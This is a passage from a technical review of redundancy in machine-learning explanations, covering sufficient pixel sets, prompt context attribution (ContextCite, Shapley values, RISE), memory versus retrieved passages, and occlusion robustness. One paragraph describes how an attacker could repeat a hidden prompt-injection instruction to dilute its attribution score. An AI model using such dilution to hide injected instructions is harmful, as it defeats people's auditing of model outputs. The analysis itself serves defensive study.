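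Their alternative separates the pixels for which the verifier finds a change that alters the label from those it can't decide. It took 74 minutes per image and kept about the same number of pixels, 207 with such a change and 249 undecided. (Both figures are averages over three images.) The distinction helps, but some of the 207 may not be needed, because the method lets undecided pixels vary during later checks, which makes it easier to find a change that alters the label. In the paper's small example with nine features, the standard search proves that one feature can be free, while the alternative lists it among those that can change the decision.

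Sets of several hundred pixels are also hard for people to use. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) criticizes guaranteed explanations in general for this problem and looks for shorter ones that hold only with high probability. Other researchers build explanations from units other than pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) searches for minimal sets of concepts that people can name. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends a method that finds minimal sets of prototypes, which are training examples that some networks compare with a new image.

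Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so counts of separate sufficient sets in full-size photographs still come from searches that replace the hidden regions with a chosen filler.

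## Repeated evidence in language model prompts

A language model accepts inputs of different lengths, so a tester can delete a sentence or a retrieved passage from a prompt and run the model on the rest without adding filler. *Context attribution* means finding which parts of a prompt led a model to produce a particular statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which looks for the parts that caused the statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which looks for parts that support it. If a model misreads a passage and gives a wrong date, the passage caused the statement but doesn't support it.

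The usual test deletes part of the prompt and measures how probable the model finds its original answer afterward. Deleting text can still change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

Prompts often contain repeated information. Documents that a search system retrieves for one question tend to overlap in content (*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, 2026). *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources of repetition, including restated instructions, conversation history and the stored memories of AI agents.

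Suppose two retrieved passages both give a drug's standard dose as 8 mg. If the model can read the dose from either, deleting one doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out scores both passages as if they were irrelevant. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) constructed a ten-sentence prompt of this kind, with a question about the latest dose and who issued it. These are six of the sentences.

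| Content of the sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is now 8 mg | 0 | 0.7 |
| The 8 mg dose is in force | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the update | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gu Ning issued the 8 mg change | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The old 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The pharmacy stocks at most 200 vials | 0 | 0 |

The scores come from a small network trained to rank supporting sentences above distractors, so they illustrate the two rules but don't show how a language model used the prompt. The two rules performed nearly equally on ordinary benchmarks. The chance of ranking a supporting sentence above a distractor was 0.784 for Shapley and 0.779 for leave-one-out on one dataset, and 0.773 for both on another. Leave-one-out was also faster, so the Shapley rule is worth the extra computing time mainly when a prompt contains duplicates.

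Deleting sentences one at a time can miss repeated evidence even when the output is measured in more detail. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) delete each sentence in turn and measure how far the model's whole probability distribution shifts at each word of the answer. Their method was about 10.7% more accurate on average than ContextCite and two other methods at finding the annotated supporting sentence. But if a sentence appears twice and the remaining copy keeps the distribution nearly the same, the measured shift is close to zero for both copies.

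### Fitting a line to random deletions

ContextCite deletes many sentences at once. In each trial, it drops each sentence with probability ½ and records the probability p of the original answer, converted to log(p/(1 − p)) so that it has no upper or lower limit. A lasso regression then predicts this value from which sentences were present, and each sentence's weight is its score. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences because the answer depended mainly on two of them.

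Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small language models on question answering and news summaries. Deleting the sentences it scored highest generally lowered the answer's probability at least as much as deleting those chosen by leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients or text similarity. But the researchers expect the linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information, because only removing every copy would then affect the answer.

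The failure gets worse as the number of copies grows. Suppose k passages state the same fact, and the converted probability is higher by L whenever at least one of them is present. With many trials and no lasso penalty, a passage's weight is the average output with it minus the average output without it. The passage changes the output only when the other k − 1 copies are missing, which happens in one of every 2ᵏ⁻¹ trials, so its weight is L/2ᵏ⁻¹. Its Shapley value is L/k.

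| Copies | Leave-one-out | Linear fit | Shapley | Chance that 32 trials never delete every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | L | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0 | L/2 | L/2 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0 | L/4 | L/3 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0 | L/16 | L/5 | 36% |
| 8 | 0 | L/128 | L/8 | 88% |

With two copies, the fit correctly predicts that deleting both lowers the output by L, but it also predicts that deleting one lowers it by L/2, when the true drop is zero. With five copies, the fit also underestimates the effect of deleting all of them, predicting a drop of 5L/16 instead of L. The lasso shrinks the fitted weights further and may set them to zero.

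The last column shows a separate problem. If no trial deletes all the copies, the data contain no evidence that any of them matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting a few trials aside to check the fit. With five copies, however, only one trial in 32 would expose the error, so a small check will usually miss it.

Dilution could matter for security. When a retrieved page contained a hidden instruction that controlled the answer, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time. An attacker who included five copies of the instruction would cut each copy's weight to a sixteenth, by the calculation above. Grouping identical sentences before the trials would prevent this, though paraphrases are harder to group.

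### Dividing payment between sources

Shapley values suit the different purpose of paying publishers for the pages that a search engine's AI uses in its answers. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) rejects leave-one-out for this purpose because it gives too little credit to redundant support. Instead, a language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources is the sum, over all points, of the highest score any source in the group receives for that point.

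This makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. If two sources support a point at 0.6 and 1.0, they share the first 0.6 equally and the stronger one gets the remaining 0.4, for totals of 0.3 and 0.7. Identical sources get equal shares. On 100 questions from the MuSiQue dataset, the overlap between the method's top sources and those people marked as relevant was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method used 5.4% of the text processing needed for a full Shapley calculation.

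Splitting credit equally gives publishers an incentive to duplicate their pages. If two publishers support a point equally well, each gets half the credit. If one of them posts its page twice and the search engine retrieves both versions, that publisher gets two-thirds. Two independent reports that confirm each other also get no more total credit than one would alone. Patel and colleagues leave extra credit for corroboration to future work.

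The scores are also closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution, because the method never reruns the original model with a source removed. A page that supports the answer gets the same score whether or not the model used it.

### Scoring only what a passage adds

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues argue that an explanation should concentrate credit rather than share it across repeated evidence. In their example, someone asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left after two blocks, B repeats the advice, and C says to take the second right. The asker turns left. They argue that a good explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost nothing, since B added no information.

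Their method, RISE, scores each unit of the prompt by its conditional mutual information with the output. This is the information that the unit provides about the output when all the other units are already known:

Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other units)

RISE(Cᵢ) = Δᵢ / (Σⱼ Δⱼ + ε).

Here Cᵢ is the unit, T is the model's output, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Mutual information is an average over many prompts, so the score describes a unit's typical role better than its role in a single answer.

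The formula doesn't produce the intended result in the café example. Once B's advice is known, A's adds nothing, so A also scores zero. The paper proves this in a corollary showing that two exact duplicates both score zero. C also adds nothing once A and B are known, so nobody gets credit for the left turn. If another unit in the prompt has a little unique information, dividing by the total gives that unit all the credit.

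The paper also states that adding a redundant unit never changes the scores of existing units. An exact copy of A is redundant by the paper's definition, yet adding the copy lowers A's score to zero, so the statement contradicts the corollary.

Any score that depends only on what a passage adds to everything else, and is zero when it adds nothing, will be zero for both of two identical passages, because each already supplies whatever the other contains. Leave-one-out and the minimum contributions of MinShap have the same property. Estimating the information more accurately wouldn't change these zero scores, since the duplicate passages really do add nothing to each other.

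Crediting exactly one copy requires a tie-break, such as order. The information in the pair splits as

I(A, B; T | rest) = I(A; T | rest) + I(B; T | A and rest).

Whichever of A and B comes first gets the entire score, and the other gets zero. The left-hand side scores the pair as a unit and needs no tie-break, but using it requires knowing which passages to group. Sengupta and colleagues include this group score in an appendix.

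*Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) compares search systems rather than passages. It treats a system's near-zero contribution, given all the others, as a sign of redundancy, and uses Shapley values to assign credit. Using separate measures for redundancy and credit also makes sense for passages, provided that a further test separates redundant passages from irrelevant ones.

### What the RISE experiments found

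Sengupta and colleagues added duplicated, paraphrased and reordered text to prompts built from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and examined cases in which the model's answer stayed the same. They measured how stable the ranking of units was, how much the top five units overlapped, and how far credit was split between copies.

| Method | Rank stability | Top-five overlap | Splitting between copies (lower is better) |
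|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The paper attributes RISE's low stability to its moving credit away from copies. But attention weights did better on all three measures, including the one for splitting. A breakdown in the appendix gives RISE a much better splitting score for duplicated text, 0.07 rather than 0.50, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two.

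A second experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and prompts with overlapping passages. RISE had a splitting score of 0.0139, compared with 0.8445 for attention weights. Deleting the units RISE ranked highest also lowered the answer's probability more than deleting those it ranked lowest. However, plain leave-one-out had the same averages and standard deviations on both measures, down to the last digit, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer RISE to leave-one-out.

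In a third result, perturbation gave the user's question 0.92 of the credit, while RISE gave it about zero. Sengupta and colleagues regard the 0.92 as a failure, because deleting the question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence. But a passage can usually answer many different questions, so the question contains information that the rest of the prompt doesn't, and by RISE's own definition it should score well above zero. The near-zero score came from RISE-Lite, a simplified version of the method, which may explain why it is so low.

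### Memory as a source that nobody can delete

A language model may also have learned the fact during training. Its memory then acts like another copy of the passage, except that a tester can't delete it from the prompt. If either the passage or memory is enough to produce the answer, and memory is always present, the answer is the same for every combination of passages. Leave-one-out, the linear fit and Shapley values then all give the passage a score of zero.

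Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn users that a passage can get a low score even if it plainly supports a statement. The low score correctly indicates that the passage was unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether the model read the answer from the passage, with memory as a backup, or ignored the passage. This resembles the two rocks thrown at one bottle, where the bottle would break even if either throw were removed, but only one rock hits it.

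### Changing the fact instead of deleting it

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether a claim in a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. They find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false value, and ask the question again. They count the claim as coming from the passages if the model gives the false value, and from memory if it repeats the original.

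For example, when the founding date in passages about the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, a model still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. When the release date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the same model answered "June 29, 1967", which shows that it used the passage.

They ran the test on 800 questions per model.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims from memory |
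|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.8 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 15.7% |

In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had citations, about the same share as for other claims. Retrieving more passages made no clear difference to the share of claims that came from memory. For the 7.6-billion-parameter model, this share was 9.1% with one passage and 7.7% with ten, a difference within sampling error.

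The percentages depend on how believable the false value is. For the 7.6-billion-parameter model, the share was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for the standard 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. A model may use the original passage to answer, then keep that answer when given the altered passage because the new date is implausible. The test would then wrongly count the first answer as coming from memory.

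Overlooked copies of the true value caused a larger error. An early version of the test changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have a body that said 2029. If a model read the year from the title, the test counted its answer as coming from memory. The true value was still visible in a title or in the question for 31% to 95% of the claims first counted as coming from memory, depending on the model and dataset. Correcting this lowered the share of claims attributed to memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7.6-billion-parameter model.

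### Why deletion separates the two so weakly

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether methods that need less computation could identify the claims from memory. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, largest drop for any passage | 0.541 to 0.667 |
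| ContextCite with 64 trials (7.6-billion model only) | 0.507 |
| Checking whether a passage supports the claim | 0.452 to 0.553 |
| Comparing the disputed word with and without the passages | 0.697 to 0.877 |

They attribute the weak leave-one-out result to redundancy. When one passage is removed, the model can still get the value from another passage or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source it originally used. The labels may also contribute to the weak result, because they record the model's response to an altered passage, while deletion measures its reliance on the original.

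The last method compares the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the passages. It does best, but mostly because it detects which values the model can produce without the passages. The 7.6-billion-parameter model could produce the value without them for 220 claims, and among these the method's AUROC fell to 0.651. The model still followed the altered passages for 191 of the 220 claims (87%). Deleting every passage would have correctly suggested that the passages were unnecessary for these claims, while changing the value showed that the model gave the passages priority over its memory.

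### One copy or all of them

The dose example shows what each kind of edit can reveal. Suppose the model's memory and both passages give 8 mg, and each source can back up the others. The table shows the answers from three models that differ only in which source they use first.

| Edit | Uses passage 1 first | Uses passage 2 first | Uses memory first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete passage 1 | 8 mg | 8 mg | 8 mg |
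| Delete both passages | 8 mg | 8 mg | 8 mg |
| Change passage 1 to 9 mg | 9 mg | 8 mg | 8 mg |
| Change passage 2 to 9 mg | 8 mg | 9 mg | 8 mg |
| Change both to 9 mg | 9 mg | 9 mg | 8 mg |

Deletion gives the same answer in all six cells. Changing both copies, the test Abbas and colleagues ran, shows whether the model's answer comes from the passages or from memory. Changing one copy at a time can also show which passage the model follows, and giving each copy a different false value could show this in a single run.

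The one-copy edits are harder to interpret because they create a conflict that the original prompt didn't have. A model might follow the majority of passages, or the copy that matches what it learned in training, even if it used a different copy when all of them agreed. Some models also flag the altered text as suspect. In about a quarter of all its records, the largest Qwen model gave the altered value but added that the source looked wrong, even though every passage had been changed consistently.

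Substitution also requires an answer with a specific value to change. About 70% of the answers in the main dataset had one, but only 16.5% and 21.8% did in two others, where the answers were long explanations or lists of names. Substitution also can't replace deletion when the practical question is whether the model would still give the same answer if a passage were missing from the search results.

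## Whether redundant regions make a model more robust

A model that can reach its decision from any of several regions should keep working when some of them disappear. This redundancy protects the model far better against separate failures than against a single event that affects every region.

### Separate failures and shared ones

Suppose any one of three regions is enough for a model to predict the correct label, and each becomes unusable with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The model fails only when all three are unusable, which happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. A model that relies on a single region fails with probability 0.2, which is 25 times as often.

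Now suppose a common cause, such as fog, also disables all three regions 5% of the time. The chance of failure becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576,

or about 0.058, and no number of extra regions can bring it below 0.05.

| Interchangeable regions | Failure, separate causes only | Failure with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.050 |

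Fog also raises each region's failure rate from 20% to 24%, but this explains little of the increase in the chance that all three fail. If separate failures become rarer, so that each region still fails 20% of the time overall, that chance is still 0.054. In photographs, neighboring regions often fail for the same reason, as when a hand in front of a cat's face covers both eyes.

Accepting any one region also makes false positives more likely, because a false clue in one place is enough to produce the label. Suppose that in photographs without a cat, each of the three regions looks like part of a cat 2% of the time, again independently. The table leaves out the fog.

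| Regions the model requires | Misses a cat | Reports a cat that isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Any two of three | 0.104 | 0.001 |
| All three | 0.488 | 0.000008 |

A model that combines evidence from several regions can therefore tolerate some loss without trusting any single region completely.

### More views, higher accuracy

Kawano and colleagues looked for a link between redundancy and accuracy in real networks. They counted the separate regions of a photograph that are each enough on their own to produce the network's label, and called them *minimal sufficient views*, after the multi-view account of training. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, a ResNet-101's accuracy rose with the number of views.

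| Views in the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 |
| 2 | 0.808 |
| 3 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.905 |
| 10 or more | 0.937 |

About two-thirds of the increase comes with the second view. The search uses only the network's own label, not the correct one, so this result doesn't follow automatically from the method.

Differences in difficulty between photographs could still produce it. Among the photographs that the network labeled "pizza", those with one view included pizzas without tomato sauce or toppings, and some things that weren't pizza. Those with more than five views included typical pizzas, which are easy to label and have many recognizable parts. The network would have given each photograph the same label with only one of its views visible, so the other views could help only if the photograph were damaged, and these accuracy figures come from undamaged photographs.

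Kawano and colleagues also compared 14 networks, from the early AlexNet to much newer transformers, on 1,000 photographs. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average number of views (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly) and only 0.50 with average confidence. But the newer networks also differ in size, design and training, any of which could raise both the number of views and the accuracy. A network that is less affected by the grey filler will recognize smaller pieces of a photograph, which leaves room for more views. For networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the correlation between views and accuracy was 0.58.

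Their closest test of robustness used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of distortion to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. For two networks, the correlation between the number of views and accuracy across the resulting 75 sets of images was 0.92. But stronger distortion probably lowers both, so this doesn't show that a network with more views on clear photographs loses less accuracy on distorted ones.

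### Any of several sets, or many parts together

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, distinguish two ways a network can tolerate missing regions. A *disjunctive* network can give a confident answer from any one of several small sets of regions. A *compositional* network bases its confidence on many regions together, so losing one lowers it only a little.

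To compare networks, they ran the beam search of Shitole and colleagues on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same grid and 90% threshold and a blurred filler. They then removed patches from each sufficient set, one at a time, and counted the reduced sets that kept at least half the original confidence. A high count indicates compositional behavior.

| Network | Sufficient sets per photograph | Patches per set | Reduced sets with at least half the confidence |
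|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and the others are transformers. The clearest comparison is between the two versions of DeiT-S, which share nearly the same design. The distilled version learned partly from a convolutional network. It has more sufficient sets than the other version, and they are smaller. It also has a fifth as many reduced sets, so distillation made it more disjunctive. ConvNeXt-T fits both descriptions because it has many small sufficient sets and thousands of reduced ones.

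The failure calculation can't use these counts directly, because the sets can overlap. Nine non-overlapping sets of eight patches would need 72 patches, but the grid has only 49. If every set shares one patch, losing that patch makes them all insufficient. The same is true of the cat classifier if it loses the face outline, which every sufficient set needs.

The number of reduced sets also depends on the size of the original sets. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, compared with 62 for a set of six. Some of the gap between DeiT-S and its distilled version may come from differences in set size.

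A change in training gives stronger evidence that gradual loss of confidence is a real property of the networks. Networks rescale their internal signals, which is called *normalization*. Layer normalization rescales a network's channels together, while batch normalization rescales each channel separately. Jiang and colleagues trained a variant of ConvNeXt-T with each kind and found 3,090 reduced sets with layer normalization and 673 with batch normalization. A similar change to a Swin-T variant lowered the number from 4,276 to 943. Both networks lost only half a percentage point of accuracy on complete photographs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few strong channels dominate the decision.

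In the ConvNeXt variant, this change left the average number of sufficient sets at 9.31 and their size at about 6.5 patches. A network can therefore have just as many sufficient sets and still lose confidence much faster when part of one is removed.

The filler also affects these results. When grey replaced blur, the number of Swin-T's reduced sets fell from 7,268 to 1,374, and its sufficient sets became smaller and more numerous, which made it look more disjunctive. Jiang and colleagues leave open which behavior is better. A compositional network might be better at expressing partial confidence, while a disjunctive one could suit tasks that need a firm decision despite missing regions.

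### Accuracy when part of the image is missing

Occlusion tests give a more direct answer by covering part of an image and measuring accuracy. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, replaced random patches of ImageNet photographs with black squares. With half of each photograph covered, DeiT-S classified 70% correctly and ResNet50 only 0.1%, although their accuracy on complete photographs differs by less than four percentage points.

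The number of sufficient sets can't explain a gap that large, since DeiT-S has about nine per photograph and ResNet50 about seven. ResNet50 also needs only about seven of the 49 patches for a confident answer when the rest are blurred, so half a photograph should usually contain enough evidence.

Another test by Naseer and colleagues suggests that the black filler itself lowers ResNet50's accuracy. They shrank each photograph and placed it in a corner of a black background, so the whole object stayed visible. DeiT-S still reached 62.9%, but ResNet50 fell to 5.4%. Shrinking the object may account for some of this loss, but Jain and colleagues also found that black squares push a ResNet toward labels such as "crossword puzzle". ResNet50 may therefore fail because of the filler and not because it lacks other regions to use.

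ConvNeXt-T is a better comparison with Swin-T because it doesn't collapse in this way. In one test in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), accuracy with the most patches removed was 88% for Swin-T, 58% for ConvNeXt-T and 1% for ResNet-50. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) also found ConvNeXt networks only slightly behind Swin networks until half of the image was missing, and far behind after that. ConvNeXt-T is therefore less robust than Swin-T in these tests, even though it has more sufficient sets. Ranking the three networks by their number of reduced sets does match their order of robustness, but three networks are too few to establish a rule.

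Real objects partly covering a target produce much smaller differences than black squares do. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) used video frames in which other objects partly hide animals, people and other targets. They trained the networks only on fully visible targets, then compared them with people on 552 images.

| | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
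|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.587 |
| DeiT-B | 0.842 | 0.783 | 0.723 |
| Swin-B | 0.918 | 0.826 | 0.744 |
| People | 0.947 | 0.862 | 0.800 |

ResNet-50 and Swin-B each lost 17.4 percentage points between the first column and the last. One transformer, ViT-B, lost only six points, but it started from a lower accuracy of 0.674. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that a network's accuracy on fully visible objects is a good predictor of its accuracy on hidden ones, and that no network they tested had an advantage specific to occlusion. Each column covers 184 images, so small differences between networks mean little.

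The pattern of the covered area probably explains part of the disagreement with the black-square tests. Kassaw and colleagues found that convolutional networks had particular difficulty with objects seen through fences or leaves, and scattered black squares resemble fences or leaves more than one large obstacle does. Naseer and colleagues found that the gap between transformers and convolutional networks narrowed considerably when they covered large blocks of the image. They believe that large blocks often remove every useful clue about the object at once, which makes such a block a common cause of failure across the redundant regions.

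### Redundant regions that share a shortcut

A sufficient region doesn't have to contain anything a person would recognize. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 photograph. They chose them by backward selection, which repeatedly masks the pixels the network's prediction depends on least. A ResNet18 classified the remaining pixels with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for whole photographs. Four people shown similar images were right 19.2% of the time, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

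They call it *overinterpretation* when a network makes a confident decision from regions with no meaningful content. On ImageNet, another network reached 90% confidence from an average of only 9% of the photograph, and many of the sufficient pixels were near the border. In one photograph of a traffic light, the sufficient pixels were in the sky.

If several patches of sky can each produce the label "traffic light", the network will keep the label when any one of them disappears. But none of them will help with a traffic light in front of a brick building, because the change of background removes them all at once. A removal test on the original photograph won't reveal this weakness.

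It isn't clear how much of this evidence comes from real patterns in the photographs. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these networks reached about 95% accuracy on selected pixels from new photographs, compared with 51% for random selections of the same size. The researchers conclude that the selected pixels contain valid statistical signals. However, the search kept the pixels that best supported the first network's label, so their positions might also reveal that label, regardless of their colors.

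The selected pixels also transferred poorly between networks trained on whole photographs. One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on a set of selected pixels, but a separately trained ResNet18 reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. A sufficient set may therefore reflect a peculiarity of one network.

Redundancy can also make unwanted behavior harder to remove from a model. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, describes a finding that reducing a model's use of one shortcut increases its dependence on others. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, make a similar argument about a network's internal pathways. A network that represents a concept in several overlapping ways can withstand small disturbances, but disabling one representation may not remove the concept.

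### Attacks that reach every copy

An attacker can change several regions in a coordinated way. Suppose a model receives two copies of a sensor reading, and the attacker can shift each reading by up to δ. With weights of (½, ½), shifting both readings in the same direction changes the output by

½δ + ½δ = δ.

With weights of (1, 0), the largest possible change is also δ. Splitting the weight therefore gives no protection against this attacker, although it would reduce the effect of independent errors. The weights (2, −1) are worse, because the attacker can raise one reading and lower the other to change the output by 3δ.

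An attack can fool an image model by adding false evidence, without removing the real evidence. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) tested DeiT and ResNet networks against an attacker who could choose the contents of a few patches. DeiT was more robust than ResNet to ordinary corruption of patches but much easier to fool with patches designed to mislead it. Once the attack covered more than four patches, about 2% of the image, it fooled both networks almost every time. Any backup regions in the rest of the photograph were still visible, but the false evidence outweighed them.

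The transformer did better against a different attack. When *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) pasted misleading textures onto photographs, DeiT-S kept 28 percentage points more accuracy than ResNet-50. The paper attributes this gap to training on heavily altered images, which DeiT-S had received and ResNet-50 had not. Giving ResNet-50 the same kind of training made it more robust. The most effective alteration was CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another. A network's tolerance of missing patches is thus a poor guide to how it will respond to an attack.

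### Training with missing regions

Changing the training while keeping the network's design fixed avoids many of the problems with comparing different networks. Kurosawa (2026) did this in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, using detectors of earthquakes and machine faults. The detectors received eight channels of data from ground sensors, a fiber-optic cable in a borehole, or vibrating machinery. *Sensor dropout* blanks each channel with probability 0.2 in every training example, so the detector has to learn to work when channels are missing.

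One of the networks was redundant by design, with eight parallel processing arms and three output heads. Kurosawa trained it with and without sensor dropout and compared it with three simpler networks. The scores below are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance.

| Network | Sensor dropout | 4 of 8 channels missing | 7 of 8 channels missing | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant design | no | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.603 |
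| Redundant design | yes | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.899 |
| Plain convolutional | yes | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional | yes | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.502 |
| Small transformer | yes | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.698 |

With every channel working, the redundant design scored about 1.000 under either kind of training. The channels contained the same information in both cases, so the improvement from 0.741 to 0.982 is good evidence that dropout turned data redundancy into model redundancy. The parallel arms weren't needed for this, since the two convolutional networks did slightly better with four channels missing and much better with seven missing.

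The results were different for noise, which has about three times the power of the signal in the last column. Training without dropout lowered the redundant design's score by 0.30, while using only one arm and one head lowered it by 0.05. Kurosawa concludes that training is the main cause of the robustness to noise. But the two convolutional networks had the same training and fell to chance, so some other part of the larger network's design must also matter.

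Similar changes in training have helped image classifiers. Carter and colleagues blanked out a random fifth of the pixels in both training and test images. For a ResNet18, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, but accuracy on corrupted ones rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. Combining five separately trained networks raised accuracy on corrupted photographs less, to 77.0%.

Both changes made the sufficient sets larger, so the more robust models needed more pixels to reach the same confidence. Blanking pixels during the test may also enlarge the sets, but this can't explain the result for the combined networks. Carter and colleagues suggest that the combination needs several networks to each find their own evidence at once. A small sufficient set can therefore mean that the model relies on only a few pixels, and counting such sets can favor the less robust model.

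Training with missing regions could help partly because the model becomes familiar with the filler. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) gives some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. It trained networks on photographs with patches from other photographs mixed in, then tested them with random patches missing. ConvNeXt networks improved, while Swin networks, which were already more robust, changed little. In video, *On Occlusions in Video Action Detection* (2024) found that hiding some of a transformer's input patches during training improved its accuracy when realistic objects blocked the view.

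Kurosawa's test is closer to the model's training, because both represent sensor failures as blank channels. A real sensor may instead get stuck at one reading or send noise. The test also removes random groups of channels, but in the borehole all eight come from different depths along one fiber-optic cable, so a break in the cable would cut off every channel below it at once.

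## Whether an explanation should show the redundant regions

If any one of several groups of channels would have been enough for a detector to raise the same alarm, an explanation can show one group or all of them. Showing only one keeps the explanation short but hides the other groups.

### The case for one minimal set

In the cat photograph, one eye and the face outline form a minimal sufficient set, {A, C}, for the label. Adding eye B would make the explanation longer but no more sufficient.

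Trimming also keeps repetition from looking like independent support, a concern that is also behind RISE, the method for scoring repeated text in prompts. Suppose two passages give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the passages are independent, the odds in favor of their answer are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If one copies the other, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A map that highlights both passages looks the same in either case, so a reader who assumes they are independent will be too confident if one is a copy. But a minimal set leaves out the second passage in both cases, so labeling copies would tell the reader more.

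Some evidence suggests that people prefer short explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarizes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 people, in which longer explanations and repeated variables slowed responses and lowered satisfaction. This finding is relevant to lists of sufficient sets, which repeat every region the sets share. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people were most accurate when each explanation had no more than eight concepts. In a study reported in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), people compared justifications for a meeting schedule. They preferred two reasons to three, and their preference for two over four was much stronger.

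However, a set of words that is enough for a model can be too short for a person. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) showed people extracts from texts and asked them to predict the model's label. With extracts of 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time, slightly less often than with random words (63%). The benefit of longer extracts leveled off at around 40% of the text. Words that a model doesn't need may still help a reader follow the passage.

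These experiments all varied the length of the explanation without isolating redundancy. Cutting four reasons to two may remove a reason the decision depended on, whereas cutting {A, B, C} to {A, C} removes only a substitute. The results support keeping explanations short, but they don't show that the substitute is the right thing to cut.

### The case for showing the alternatives

The sets {A, C} and {B, C} explain the label "cat" equally well. If a search returns only one of them, two people could receive different explanations of the same decision, and neither would learn that another existed.

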